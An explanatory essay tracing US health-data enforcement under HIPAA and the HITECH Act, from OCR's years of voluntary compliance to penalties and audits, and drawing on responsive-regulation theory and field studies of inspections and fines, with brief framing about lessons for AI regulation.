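# From voluntary compliance to audits and tiered penalties: US health-data enforcement and what it offers AI regulation

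## Health-data enforcement before 2009, and the terms used

When a regulator learns that firms are breaking a rule, it can help them comply or punish them. If hospital clerks keep leaving patients' files where visitors can read them, for example, an official can explain the rule, ask for new procedures and close the case once the hospital has adopted them. This costs little and may protect the next patient within weeks. The official can also fine the hospital. A fine takes longer and invites an appeal, but other hospitals hear about it. An agency that does both must decide how long to keep helping and what has to happen before it starts issuing fines.

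US health-data law is a well-documented case of an agency that first helped organizations comply and later punished violations. Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began enforcing the law's privacy rules in April 2003 and fined nobody for the next five years. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act (Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health), which brought larger penalties, compulsory audits and a second set of enforcers. Legislators who want to turn AI developers' promises about safety and data into enforceable duties have to make the same decisions about enforcement, usually with much less experience to go on.

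### Who must comply, and with what

HIPAA applies to only some of those who hold medical information. HHS's *Civil Money Penalties* (2003), the department's first enforcement rule, lists three groups: health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that process health transactions for others), and health care providers that send health information electronically in certain standard transactions, such as billing an insurer. The statute calls these "covered entities". Many of them pass patient data to contractors such as billing companies, and since the HITECH Act these contractors have also faced HIPAA penalties. The term "regulated entity" includes both covered entities and these contractors.

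The duties that matter most here come from the Privacy Rule and the Security Rule. Under the Privacy Rule, which most covered entities had to follow from 14 April 2003, a regulated entity may use or disclose patient information only as the rule permits or requires. *Is There Bite to HIPAA's Privacy Rule?* (Chavis, 2007) quotes a health lawyer's example of a violation, in which a nurse tells someone with no part in a patient's care about that patient's condition. Under the Security Rule, which most had to follow from 20 April 2005, regulated entities must protect electronic records with administrative, physical and technical safeguards. For example, a hospital must control which staff can open a patient's electronic file. A hospital can break the Security Rule for years without any records leaking, and its patients would have no way of knowing.

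Within HHS, the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) has enforced the Privacy Rule from the start. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that runs the public health insurance programmes, enforced the Security Rule at first, but OCR now enforces both. The Justice Department handles criminal cases. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, as the privacy scholar Solove points out, so they have to take grievances under the federal law to the regulator.

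### One lost laptop, and what can follow

One imagined case can introduce the terms used in HIPAA enforcement. An apparently unencrypted laptop holding the records of 10,000 patients disappears from a hospital manager's car. The rest of the case follows the process described in the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule Compliance* for 2024, with some procedural detail from Iacurci's *HIPAA Enforcement and Penalties* (2018), a practice guide for lawyers.

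OCR first has to hear about the laptop. A patient may file a complaint, and she has 180 days to do it from when she knew, or should have known, of the loss. If nobody complains but a newspaper runs the story, OCR can open a *compliance review*, which is an investigation that begins without a complaint. (Today the hospital would also have to report the breach itself, and such reports are a regular source of compliance reviews. Before 2009 HIPAA had no breach notification rule.)

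OCR closes many cases at intake, without investigating. It closes complaints that arrive too late or concern a firm outside HIPAA, and it resolves many eligible ones with technical assistance, meaning that it advises the hospital on how to comply. If OCR does investigate, its staff interview people, request documents and sometimes visit the site. If they find too little evidence of a violation, for example because the disk turns out to have been encrypted, OCR sends a closure letter.

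If OCR finds a violation, it will generally first seek *corrective action*, the steps a firm takes to fix the problem. The hospital might encrypt its remaining laptops, retrain its staff, rewrite its policy on taking devices home and send OCR the proof. The case can end there, without a payment.

When the facts are worse, OCR seeks a *resolution agreement*. Suppose the hospital had already lost two laptops and ignored warnings from its own technicians. OCR would tell the hospital that it is ready to impose a penalty but willing to negotiate. The hospital would typically pay a settlement worth a fraction of the potential penalty, accept a corrective action plan and submit to monitoring for perhaps one to three years. OCR classes this as informal enforcement, even when the settlement runs to millions of dollars.

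If the talks fail, or the hospital later breaks the agreement, OCR can impose a *civil money penalty*. This is a fine in the strict sense, a formal sanction that involves no criminal charges and can be appealed. OCR gives the hospital 30 days to submit evidence in its defence, then issues a notice of proposed determination with its findings and the amount. The hospital has 90 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. If it does not, the penalty becomes final.

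An *audit* starts before anything has been lost. OCR picks a hospital and checks whether it is following the rules, and the auditor may find the unencrypted laptops before any go missing.

The harsher outcomes, settlement payments and civil money penalties, remain rare. The HHS Office for Civil Rights reports that in 2024 it resolved 28,228 complaints and completed several hundred compliance reviews, and that only 22 investigations ended in a settlement payment or penalty.

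### The original penalty

In 1996, Congress capped HIPAA fines at $100 per violation and $25,000 per calendar year for all violations of an identical requirement. At $100 each, a firm reached the annual cap with its 250th violation of a requirement, and further violations of it that year added nothing to the fine. Even if HHS had counted each of the 10,000 patients on the lost laptop as a separate violation, the fine would have been at most $25,000, or $2.50 per patient. The cap applied to each requirement separately, so a hospital that violated four requirements could have owed up to $100,000 for the year, which is still a small sum for a large hospital.

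The statute also ruled out a penalty in several situations. HHS could not fine a firm that did not know of the violation and would not have known with reasonable diligence. Nor could it fine a firm whose failure had a reasonable cause, short of "willful neglect", if the firm corrected the problem within a set time. Conduct punishable as a crime fell outside the civil penalty too, and HHS could reduce or waive any fine that seemed excessive for the failure involved. So a hospital with an ordinary excuse for the missing laptop, which promptly encrypted the rest, owed nothing as a matter of law. A good part of the leniency that critics later blamed on HHS was Congress's doing. (Not all of it, since willful neglect enjoyed no such protection.)

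Congress had written that the Secretary of HHS "shall impose" a penalty on violators, which sounds like an order. When HHS drafted its full enforcement rule, one commenter asked how the department could then settle anything informally. HHS replied in *HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2006) that the duty to penalise arises only once the department formally determines that a violation occurred, and that before then it may resolve the matter in other ways. In effect, OCR could avoid the mandatory fine as long as it made no formal finding. Winston Wilkinson, who then headed OCR, told the Washington Post that his office tried to exhaust assistance and education before making any finding of a violation (Stein, 2006, *Medical Privacy Law Nets No Fines*).

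### The voluntary years

In the interim rule of 17 April 2003, published three days after the Privacy Rule's compliance date, HHS undertook to "seek and promote voluntary compliance", with guidance and technical assistance for firms that were still learning the rules. The department had taken the same approach the previous October for the parts of HIPAA that CMS enforced. It expected enforcement to be "primarily complaint driven" and to advance in steps, with chances for the firm to show that it complied or to submit a plan to correct problems.

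The 2003 rule covered only procedure (notices, hearings and subpoenas). HHS left the method for counting violations and calculating fines to a later rule, which took effect on 16 March 2006. For almost three years, the department could impose fines but had no finished rule for calculating them. This may explain some of the early restraint, but it can't explain why HHS still did not impose fines after March 2006.

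By early 2008, according to Solove's summary, people had filed more than 33,000 complaints. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) had investigated about 8,000 of them, and about 5,600 had led to corrective action, but OCR had imposed no fines. (Fierce Healthcare reported 33,916 complaints through February of that year, which dates the first figure.) By the end of May, according to OCR's *Numbers at a Glance May 2008*, it had received 36,374 complaints and closed 29,545, roughly 20,000 of them without an investigation. Of the 9,548 it did investigate, 6,392 ended in corrective action and 3,156 in a finding of no violation.

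The figure of 20,000 uninvestigated complaints looks worse than it is. Robinsue Frohboese, OCR's principal deputy director, told the Los Angeles Times that many of them concerned events from before enforcement began, and that others involved firms or conduct that HIPAA did not cover. The lack of fines in the cases OCR did investigate is harder to explain. OCR obtained changes in two-thirds of those cases, more than 6,000 in all, and found none that called for a civil fine. By the end of October the totals had risen to 40,248 complaints and 7,429 cases with required changes, according to a trade newsletter's review reported by American Medical News (2008).

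Criminal enforcement added little. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of medical privacy law is questioned*, OCR had referred 426 complaints to the Justice Department by the spring of 2008, and there had been about half a dozen prosecutions nationwide. Most involved clerical workers who stole patients' details to commit fraud, and it wasn't clear that OCR's referrals had prompted any of them.

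"No fines" is a narrower claim than "no payments". By September 2008, the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Compliance and Enforcement* page had a heading for a "Resolution Agreement", a kind of settlement that usually includes a payment. Press and trade accounts often call these payments fines, and firms may not care much about the difference. The legal difference is that a firm that settles agrees to pay, and HHS makes no formal determination against it. The great majority of payments have come through these settlements. In 2014, Solove counted 22 resolution agreements since 2003 and one civil money penalty.

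### The argument over voluntary compliance

HHS had a reasonable case for its approach, which it set out at length in 2006 when commenters accused it of lax enforcement. The rules were new and many firms found them confusing. Complaints covered every part of the Privacy Rule and involved everyone from solo practitioners to hospitals and pharmacy chains, so following them up led OCR to problems that a programme of planned reviews, probably aimed at large institutions, would have missed. Informal fixes were also quick, while a formal proceeding would have taken up both sides' time and money as the patient waited. Speed mattered because some of the most common complaints came from patients who could not get their own records. These patients mostly want the records, and a call from OCR may produce them long before a hearing would.

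In comments to Stein, two industry groups, the American Hospital Association and the American Academy of Family Physicians, praised the emphasis on voluntary compliance. Two years later, Frohboese argued that where OCR found noncompliance, it had secured "systemic change that benefits all individuals", including retrained staff and altered computer systems.

The evidence HHS offered was weaker than the argument. HHS reported that by the end of October 2005 it had "resolved or otherwise closed" 68 percent of some 16,000 privacy complaints, and that firms were cooperating well. But complaints that OCR rejected for lack of jurisdiction also counted as closed, so the percentage measures how quickly OCR processed complaints. The cooperation HHS described came from firms that investigators had already contacted. HHS had no systematic way to tell how firms behaved when nobody had complained about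 them.

Critics suspected that weak enforcement gave health organisations little reason to comply. William Braithwaite of the eHealth Initiative, a non-profit research and advocacy group, told Stein that health organisations had no fear of fines or bad publicity and that "as long as they respond, they essentially get amnesty". A consultant in Oregon said health organisations saw no reason to worry because HHS wasn't doing anything. Another compared the arrangement to a highway with no police on it. Peter Swire, a law professor who had helped write the HIPAA regulations, noted that agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission pick out significant cases to send a message to a whole industry, and that HHS had not done this. The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Enforcement Rule*, a trade guide written much later, says firms got the impression that compliance was optional.

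Some of these witnesses sold compliance advice, so they stood to gain if hospitals worried about enforcement. But they had at least one piece of outside evidence. A survey by the American Health Information Management Association, a professional body for medical records staff, found that providers were not fully complying and that compliance was falling. HHS had cited the association's April 2005 survey for a more encouraging finding, that over two-thirds of hospital patients had some understanding of their privacy rights. The two findings are compatible, but the one about providers bears more directly on whether enforcement was working.

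Wilkinson said OCR did so little beyond answering complaints because his staff was too small and because voluntary compliance had gone so well that there had "not been a need to go out and look". The first reason undermines the second, since an office without the staff to look for violations can't know that there are none. By June 2006 OCR had begun only a "handful" of compliance reviews of its own and had finished one, about a radiology centre that threw old patient files into an unsecured bin. The centre agreed to hire a disposal company and paid no fine.

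The most damaging evidence concerned the Security Rule, and it came from inside HHS. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2008), in *Nationwide Review of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, examined how CMS had enforced that rule between October 2003 and August 2007. CMS had conducted no compliance reviews in that time and had no procedures for conducting them. It relied on complaints, and few came. CMS's own tally, in a statistics report by CMS (2008), shows 313 security complaints by the end of April 2008, three years after most firms had to comply; 47 had closed through corrective action. (The Inspector General gives a higher number, 413, but seems to have taken it from a count of every kind of complaint CMS had received.)

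The auditors then inspected hospitals, which CMS had not done. At the first, they found significant vulnerabilities in the systems protecting patients' electronic records. Audits at seven more were still under way, with similar preliminary results. Eight hospitals can't represent a whole industry, but the finding matters because, as the auditors observed, complaints would not generally reveal weaknesses of this kind. For example, a patient has no way of knowing that half the hospital can open her file, though she may well find out if a nurse gossips about her.

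CMS rejected the criticism, replying that its complaint-driven process had furthered voluntary compliance, that firms moved quickly to fix problems once contacted, and that few if any of the violations it had seen were intentional. It also objected that the Inspector General was judging a whole enforcement programme by the presence or absence of one tool. It did accept the recommendation to set up procedures for compliance reviews, and had already hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2007 to carry some out. The CMS report *2008 HIPAA Compliance Reviews* covers ten of them. CMS chose all ten because of a complaint, a media report or a referral from OCR, so even the new reviews went only to firms that had already attracted attention. In a later follow-up, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nationwide Rollup Review*, the auditors again concluded that CMS's oversight and enforcement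 had not been sufficient to ensure that hospitals and other covered entities implemented the Security Rule.

The voluntary years are easier to defend for the privacy rule than for the security rule. A helpful regulator was a reasonable approach to privacy complaints in the first two or three years, when hospitals were still learning and patients could often see the harm. It was a poor approach to security, because enforcement depended on complaints about problems that complainants could not see.

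### What the HITECH Act changed

Congress passed the HITECH Act in February 2009 as part of that year's economic recovery law. Its main changes to HIPAA enforcement, with the dates on which they arrived, were these:

- February 2009: Congress raised the maximum penalties, tied their size to the firm's degree of fault, and gave state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) the power to sue over HIPAA violations.
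- 23 September 2009: covered entities had to begin notifying patients and HHS of breaches.
- October 2009: HHS issued an interim rule that wrote the new penalties into its enforcement regulations.
- 17 February 2010: HHS came under a duty to audit regulated entities periodically.
- 23 September 2013: contractors became directly liable for violations of the Security Rule and parts of the Privacy Rule, under a final rule that HHS had published in January.

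## Deciding when to move from advice to penalties

Larger penalties are of little use until a regulator decides when to impose them. Suppose a hospital saves $200,000 a year by letting all staff open any patient's electronic file instead of paying for access controls, and an inspector finds out. Writers on regulation give three main answers to what the inspector should do: advise the hospital, punish it, or advise it first and punish it if it refuses to change. The best answer depends a good deal on why the hospital broke the rule, which the inspector usually doesn't know.

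### The case for advice

Supporters of cooperation believe that most firms want to obey the law but often don't know how. Advice is also quicker than litigation, as HHS argued when defending its voluntary approach.

Ayres and Braithwaite don't hold this view, but their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which made graduated enforcement famous, offers some good evidence for it. Braithwaite followed nursing home inspectors at work and found that for-profit homes quite often agreed to expensive changes, even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. When he asked why, managers said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed.

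Cooperation also lets an inspector accept a better solution than the one the rules require. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes a California manufacturer that was legally required to install a scrubber. The company convinced the local air pollution agency that switching to a thicker oil would cut hydrocarbon emissions more than the scrubber would, and saved millions of dollars.

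Punishment also has drawbacks. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. Conscientious managers resent an inspector who treats them as crooks. Firms look for loopholes, the regulator writes narrower rules to close them, and businesses teach one another how to fight inspections. Hodges, who makes a more recent case for cooperation, argues that the evidence that deterrence affects behaviour is limited, and that regulators should ask instead how to influence what firms do next.

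Chester Bowles, who ran the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, gave a much-quoted estimate of how many firms are willing to comply. He reckoned that about 20 percent would comply with any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would comply as long as the threat to punish the 5 percent was convincing. This is one administrator's impression, and *Building Better Compliance*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, criticizes corporate enforcement for still relying too much on such "aphorisms and hunches." Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't support relying on advice alone, because three-quarters of firms would comply only if they believed the regulator would punish evaders.

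### The arithmetic of deterrence

Deterrence theorists don't rely on good will. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in some other way. Offenders, on his account, have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. For a firm that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk as such, this gives a simple condition for compliance:

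*detection probability × penalty > gain from violating*

Detection probability is the chance that the regulator finds the violation and acts on it. If the hospital gains $200,000 and the detection probability is 2 percent, the penalty must exceed $10 million to outweigh the gain, because 2 percent of $10 million is $200,000. If the detection probability is ten times higher, at 20 percent, the penalty need only exceed $1 million, a tenth as much.

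There are at least two reasons not to rely on catching a few offenders and fining them enormously, even though catching fewer saves money. First, Becker himself reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Second, a firm can't pay more than it has. If the hospital could raise only $3 million, no fine would deter it at a detection probability of 2 percent. Legal writers call this problem the "deterrence trap".

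Corrective action alone adds nothing to the penalty side of the condition. If OCR catches the hospital and only makes it install access controls, the hospital starts paying what it should have paid all along and keeps what it saved in the meantime. A hospital that cared only about profit would wait until OCR contacted it. HIPAA's original cap of $25,000 a year wouldn't have changed that, because even if detection were certain, the penalty would have been only an eighth of the hospital's savings.

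Managers may not make this calculation. Parker (2013), in *The War on Cartels and the Social Meaning of Deterrence*, points out that the case for tough sanctions rests on the assumptions that businesspeople know the law, expect the authorities to catch them, and then calculate that they should comply. She questions these assumptions using a survey of Australian businesspeople and interviews with 25 people who had taken part in cartels.

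### A penalty that rises with repetition

Under graduated enforcement, the penalty also depends on the firm's record. Suppose first that the fine is always $600,000, regardless of the hospital's record, and that the chance of detection is 20 percent a year. Breaking the rule saves the hospital $200,000 a year and exposes it to $120,000 in expected fines, for an expected gain of $80,000. Over two years, it breaks the rule both times and expects to gain $160,000.

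Now suppose the regulator raises the fine to $1.5 million for a second offence. A hospital caught in the first year faces an expected fine of $300,000 in the second, which is more than the $200,000 it would save, so it complies.

The higher fine has much less effect on the hospital's choice in the first year. Violating that year still brings in $80,000 on average. It also carries a 20 percent chance of a record, which would cost the hospital the $80,000 it could otherwise expect in the second year. That risk reduces the expected value of violating by $16,000, to $64,000. Raising the second fine to $15 million makes no difference, because the hospital can avoid it by complying in the second year. If the first penalty is low, a calculating firm can cheat until the regulator catches it once.

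To change the first choice, the regulator has to attach a cost to the record that later good behaviour can't remove. Suppose that a hospital with a record must pay for a year of outside monitoring at $400,000. A 20 percent chance of this costs $80,000, which is more than $64,000, and so the hospital complies in the first year. (It violates in the second, because in this example there is no third year to worry about.)

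### Why repeated dealings matter

Scholz argues that most regulation already carries such a cost, because a flexible regulator saves firms money and can withdraw that flexibility. He illustrates this with a pollution example, based partly on two California cases and partly hypothetical. Each cell gives the firm's annual cost and the annual cut in pollution.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces to the letter |
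|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

If the firm and the regulator met only once, the firm would evade, because evasion costs it $1 million less whatever the regulator does. The regulator would enforce the rules strictly, because that removes 25 more tons whatever the firm does. The result would be a $3 million cost to the firm and 75 tons removed, although both would prefer $2 million and 100 tons. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

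Suppose instead that the firm and the regulator meet every year and the regulator plays "tit for tat", starting out flexible and then copying the firm's last move. A firm that evades once saves $1 million this year but faces strict enforcement next year, when it pays $4 million instead of $2 million even if it goes back to complying. Evasion is therefore worthwhile only if the firm values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today. Scholz puts that value at about 80 cents for an average industrial company, whose cost of capital is around 20 percent, so such a company does better by complying.

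The regulator also has to forgive past violations. Scholz considers a regulator that permanently denies flexible treatment to firms with too many minor evasions. This would discourage a lot of small cheating, but a blacklisted firm would have nothing to gain from reform.

Ayres and Braithwaite reach the same policy, tit for tat, without assuming that firms only want money. The managers in Braithwaite's fieldwork had mixed motives. He watched one nursing home administrator who was by turns caring, dictatorial and careful with money. Opening with threats offends such a manager's sense of responsibility, but a regulator who never threatens lets her put money ahead of compliance. It is encouraging that both views of motive lead to tit for tat, but agreement between two theories isn't evidence that a policy works, and Ayres and Braithwaite themselves called for more empirical research.

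### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite draw graduated enforcement as a pyramid, in which the size of each layer stands for its share of enforcement activity. Their example has six layers. If a hospital regulator had all of them, the access-control case could go like this:

1. *Persuasion.* The inspector explains the duty and agrees a date for the new controls. Most cases should end here.
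2. *Warning letter.* The date passes and the hospital has done nothing. The regulator describes the violation in writing and says what will happen next.
3. *Civil money penalty.* The hospital ignores the letter, so the regulator fines it.
4. *Criminal prosecution.* The hospital pays the fine and carries on as before. Prosecutors bring charges.
5. *Temporary suspension of the licence.* The hospital still refuses, and it may not operate until it complies.
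6. *Permanent revocation.* The hospital closes for good.

The enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion and warnings, which are enough for a willing hospital. Fines and prosecution come next, for a hospital that weighs the penalty against the gain from breaking the rules. Suspension and revocation are for firms that respond to neither. Some regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who so resented government orders that they let the authorities close their facilities. A firm that reforms at any level returns to friendlier treatment. OCR's sequence of technical assistance, corrective action, settlement and civil money penalty resembles the lower half of the pyramid.

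Advice works only if firms believe that penalties will follow if they ignore it. If a hospital knows that each refusal will bring only another letter, it can treat the inspector's advice as optional. Firms can also gain by delaying. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which firms put off compliance, even when complying would be cheaper than the penalty, because they expect to bargain for a better deal. Penalties that rise while a firm delays can remove that advantage.

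A penalty can be too severe to be believable. If a regulator's only power is to close hospitals, it can't credibly threaten the only hospital in town over access controls, because the hospital knows that no politician would allow the closure. Ayres and Braithwaite make the same point about agencies whose only real sanction is to take a television station off the air. The pyramid therefore needs its middle layers, so that for any violation the regulator has a measure it could plausibly use right away.

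Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky's study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that hardly ever used their enormous powers. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns" and suggest that their powers may have let them regulate gently. This may be right, but the study couldn't measure whether the agencies achieved their goals. If a regulator never fines anyone, it may be because fear of its powers made every firm comply or because no firm was afraid of it, and an outside observer couldn't tell which was true of HIPAA's first five years.

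Firms can also believe that penalties are harsher than they are. The sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors who could expect only tiny fines from the courts, so they played up the humiliation of appearing in court. This kind of bluff works only until a firm chooses to fight in court.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation. If the industry abuses that freedom, the government moves to "enforced self-regulation", where each firm writes its own rules, the government approves them, and officials enforce them if the firm doesn't. The next steps are ordinary government rules with discretionary punishment, and then rules with automatic punishment. The threat of escalation gives trade associations a reason to discipline members whose conduct could bring stricter rules for everyone.

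Some regulators and scholars would start with something stricter than advice. *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020), a blog post on applications of the theory, describes energy-efficiency regulators who started strict and relaxed once they knew how firms behaved. Rechtschaffen (2000), writing about US environmental law, would keep deterrence as the foundation and add compliance assistance, more flexibility and mandatory disclosure.

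### Where escalation can fail

Some firms escalate the conflict instead of giving in. Parker (2006) studied this in Australian cartel enforcement in *The “Compliance” Trap*. A regulator that can't fine firms heavily enough may try to add moral weight to the penalty by telling offenders they did something wrong. This can work if the public and politicians agree. If they don't, businesses see the message as unfair or stigmatising, which is likely to hurt compliance in the long run, and big companies lobby to weaken the regulator. Most regulators then avoid the fight by enforcing the law softly and ineffectively. According to Parker and Nielsen, in *The Fels Effect*, the Australian competition regulator's chair, Allan Fels, had promoted tough enforcement aggressively in the media, and opinions of his approach were sharply divided.

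Ayres and Braithwaite would advise regulators to presume good faith, give plenty of warning and keep threats in the background. This should reduce resentment, but it can't supply the missing political support, which has to come from the legislators who passed the rule. The danger probably depends on which duty was broken. Few hospital managers would defend gossiping about a patient, but some may see a missing risk assessment as just paperwork. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* also distinguishes support for a law's content from agreement about guilt. A manager can think a rule is right and still resent a fine for an honest mistake.

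Escalation also assumes that the regulator sees each firm often enough to judge how it responds. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, object that many regulators don't. Scholz reports that around 1980 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy division had one for every 63. His model treats uncertainty about a firm's conduct as a longer wait between rounds. If a dollar next year is worth 80 cents today, a dollar in four years is worth about 41 cents. In his pollution example, a firm that expected the regulator to take four years to discover what it had done would therefore do better to evade.

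Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a profit-minded firm that the regulator will meet only once, but they note that punishing every such firm would cost too much, except for the most serious offences. Their partial answer is publicity, because firms in an industry talk to one another and one well-known case can warn the rest. A hospital that hears of such a case learns how severely the regulator may punish violations, but not whether anyone will check its own access controls.

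Even frequent inspections don't help if the regulator can't afford to act on what it finds. A hospital with good lawyers may reasonably bet that a small agency will drop a contested case. Cooperation by some firms frees money to spend on the rest. Scholz imagines a regulator with $100 to spend on each of 100 firms. Once 40 of them cooperate and need only $80 each, it has $800 more for the other 60. Firms can also pay part of the cost of their own punishment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, persuaded Gulf Oil and the brokerage E. F. Hutton to pay for independent lawyers to report publicly on their misconduct. John Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, a page on his website, adds a "pyramid of networked escalation", in which a weak regulator brings in other organisations as it escalates. All of this helps, but a firm has little reason to pay for its own investigation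 unless it thinks the regulator could win without the firm's help.

Finally, a regulator may keep choosing advice over penalties because it has been captured, meaning that it has come to serve the firms it supervises. The Australian study found less prosecution where an agency regulated few firms in a single industry, where the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and where many inspectors had come from the industry. These conditions favor capture as much as trust. The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors, give each agency several industries and limit its discretion, but Ayres and Braithwaite argue that all three make cooperation harder. They would instead give public interest groups a role in enforcement, so that a trade union, for example, could check whether a factory had kept its promises. This works best where the group can see the problem, as factory workers can see a missing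 guard on a machine. It would help less with the Security Rule, where problems are harder to see.

### A checklist for regulators

Graduated enforcement depends on the six conditions below. A regulator that does not meet the first should usually fund inspections before seeking larger fines, because if a violation has a 2 percent chance of being detected, the fine needed to deter it may be more than any firm could pay.

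| Condition | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| The regulator can find violations. | Nearly all cases start with a complaint or a news story, and spot checks turn up serious problems that nobody had reported. |
| The duties are clear enough to judge. | Two inspectors look at the same facts and disagree about whether the firm complied. |
| The firm and the regulator meet repeatedly. | Years pass between visits, or inspectors arrive without knowing what the firm promised last time. |
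| The harshest measure is credible. | A firm that keeps refusing gets another warning, or officials admit that they could never use their main sanction. |
| The regulator has enough money and staff. | It drops or cheaply settles strong cases when a firm threatens to contest them. |
| Findings lead to consequences. | Inspectors find the same violation at the same firm again, and nobody has checked whether the firm made the correction it promised. |

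## Evidence that inspections, fines and escalation change conduct

The best field evidence on inspections and penalties comes from workplace safety, pollution and tax, where researchers can count injuries, measure discharges or audit tax returns. They can't count the patient files that an unauthorized person could have opened, so the findings apply only partly to health data.

### Do inspections prevent injuries?

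Safety inspections are hard to evaluate because inspectors tend to go where something has already gone wrong. A factory that has just had a serious accident gets a visit, and its injury rate usually falls afterwards even if the visit didn't help, because an ordinary year tends to follow a bad one.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency could have chosen but didn't. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent, relative to the comparison firms. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for injuries runs from a 2.1 percent fall to a 17.7 percent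 fall.

In congressional testimony of the same title, Levine (2012) explained why the team didn't use the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find gaps in a firm's log and order it to keep better records, so recorded injuries can rise just after a visit that made the workplace safer. In the late 1980s, for example, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled after OSHA, the federal safety agency, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records. The team used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's reasons for recording those. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspections hurt business, although their estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8 percent.

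Levine told Congress that the study was a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The Department of Labor disagreed in its review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, and rated the causal evidence "moderate". The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had selected but didn't have the full list it selected them from, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The rating seems fair, and the two groups did have similar injury trends before the inspections.

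OSHA's later Site-Specific Targeting programme listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and when a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software picked at random which ones it should visit. The same three researchers studied 13,251 of these workplaces from 2001 to 2010. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, the randomly picked workplaces had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, averaged over four years. The result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time).

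The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. Part of the gap arises because the 3 percent figure compares workplaces by whether they were picked in the lottery, not by whether they were inspected. The appendix shows that, three years after the lottery, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the workplaces picked but also 24 percent of the rest. The lottery therefore determined whether an inspection took place for only about half of the workplaces, so a 3 percent difference between the groups implies something closer to 6 percent per inspection. The longer period and the choice of statistical model presumably account for the remainder. The 3 percent figure deserves considerable weight because the researchers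 had committed to that analysis in advance.

The federal study's results also warrant caution because they rely on injuries that employers reported to OSHA, and an employer who wants to avoid a second visit has a reason to report fewer. OSHA audits a sample of these reports and has found little misreporting, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't observe the size of any such bias.

*Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) reports a separate trial of 2,520 worksites. Some received a letter warning them about their high injury rate, and some received both a letter and an inspection. Neither approach had a statistically significant effect. But the trial could rule out only very large effects, such as a fall of more than 40 percent in injury rates after an inspection, so its results are consistent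 with either a 9 percent improvement or no improvement.

An inspection probably prevents 3 to 10 percent of serious injuries at a dangerous workplace for several years. Arnold Ventures estimates that each inspection costs OSHA about $3,400 and, on a conservative count, prevents 0.8 serious injuries. At $4,250 per injury prevented, excluding what the employer spends on repairs, inspections are good value. But OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*). If inspections changed conduct only at the workplaces inspected, most workers would not benefit.

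### How a fine affects other firms

A fine can deter violations at firms other than the one fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied water pollution from US pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills in the state was almost as strong as on the fined mill, so in a state with 20 mills, nearly all of the improvement would come from the 19 that were not fined.

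Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. A mill manager can't directly observe how willing the state is to punish, so she judges by what happens to other mills and raises her estimate when one of them is fined. If hospital managers think the same way, HHS gave up a lot of deterrence by fining nobody for five years, because even one fine would have given thousands of hospitals new evidence that it was willing to punish.

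Violations were already rare, though, with roughly 98 percent of plants within the limit for suspended solids, one of the main pollutants. A two-thirds cut therefore means going from about two violating plants in a hundred to fewer than one. The study was also observational. Regulators choose when to fine, and a state that starts fining mills may get tougher in other ways during the same year. Shimshack and Ward try to separate the effect of fines from that of other monitoring and enforcement, which helps, but no statistical adjustment can guarantee that nothing else changed.

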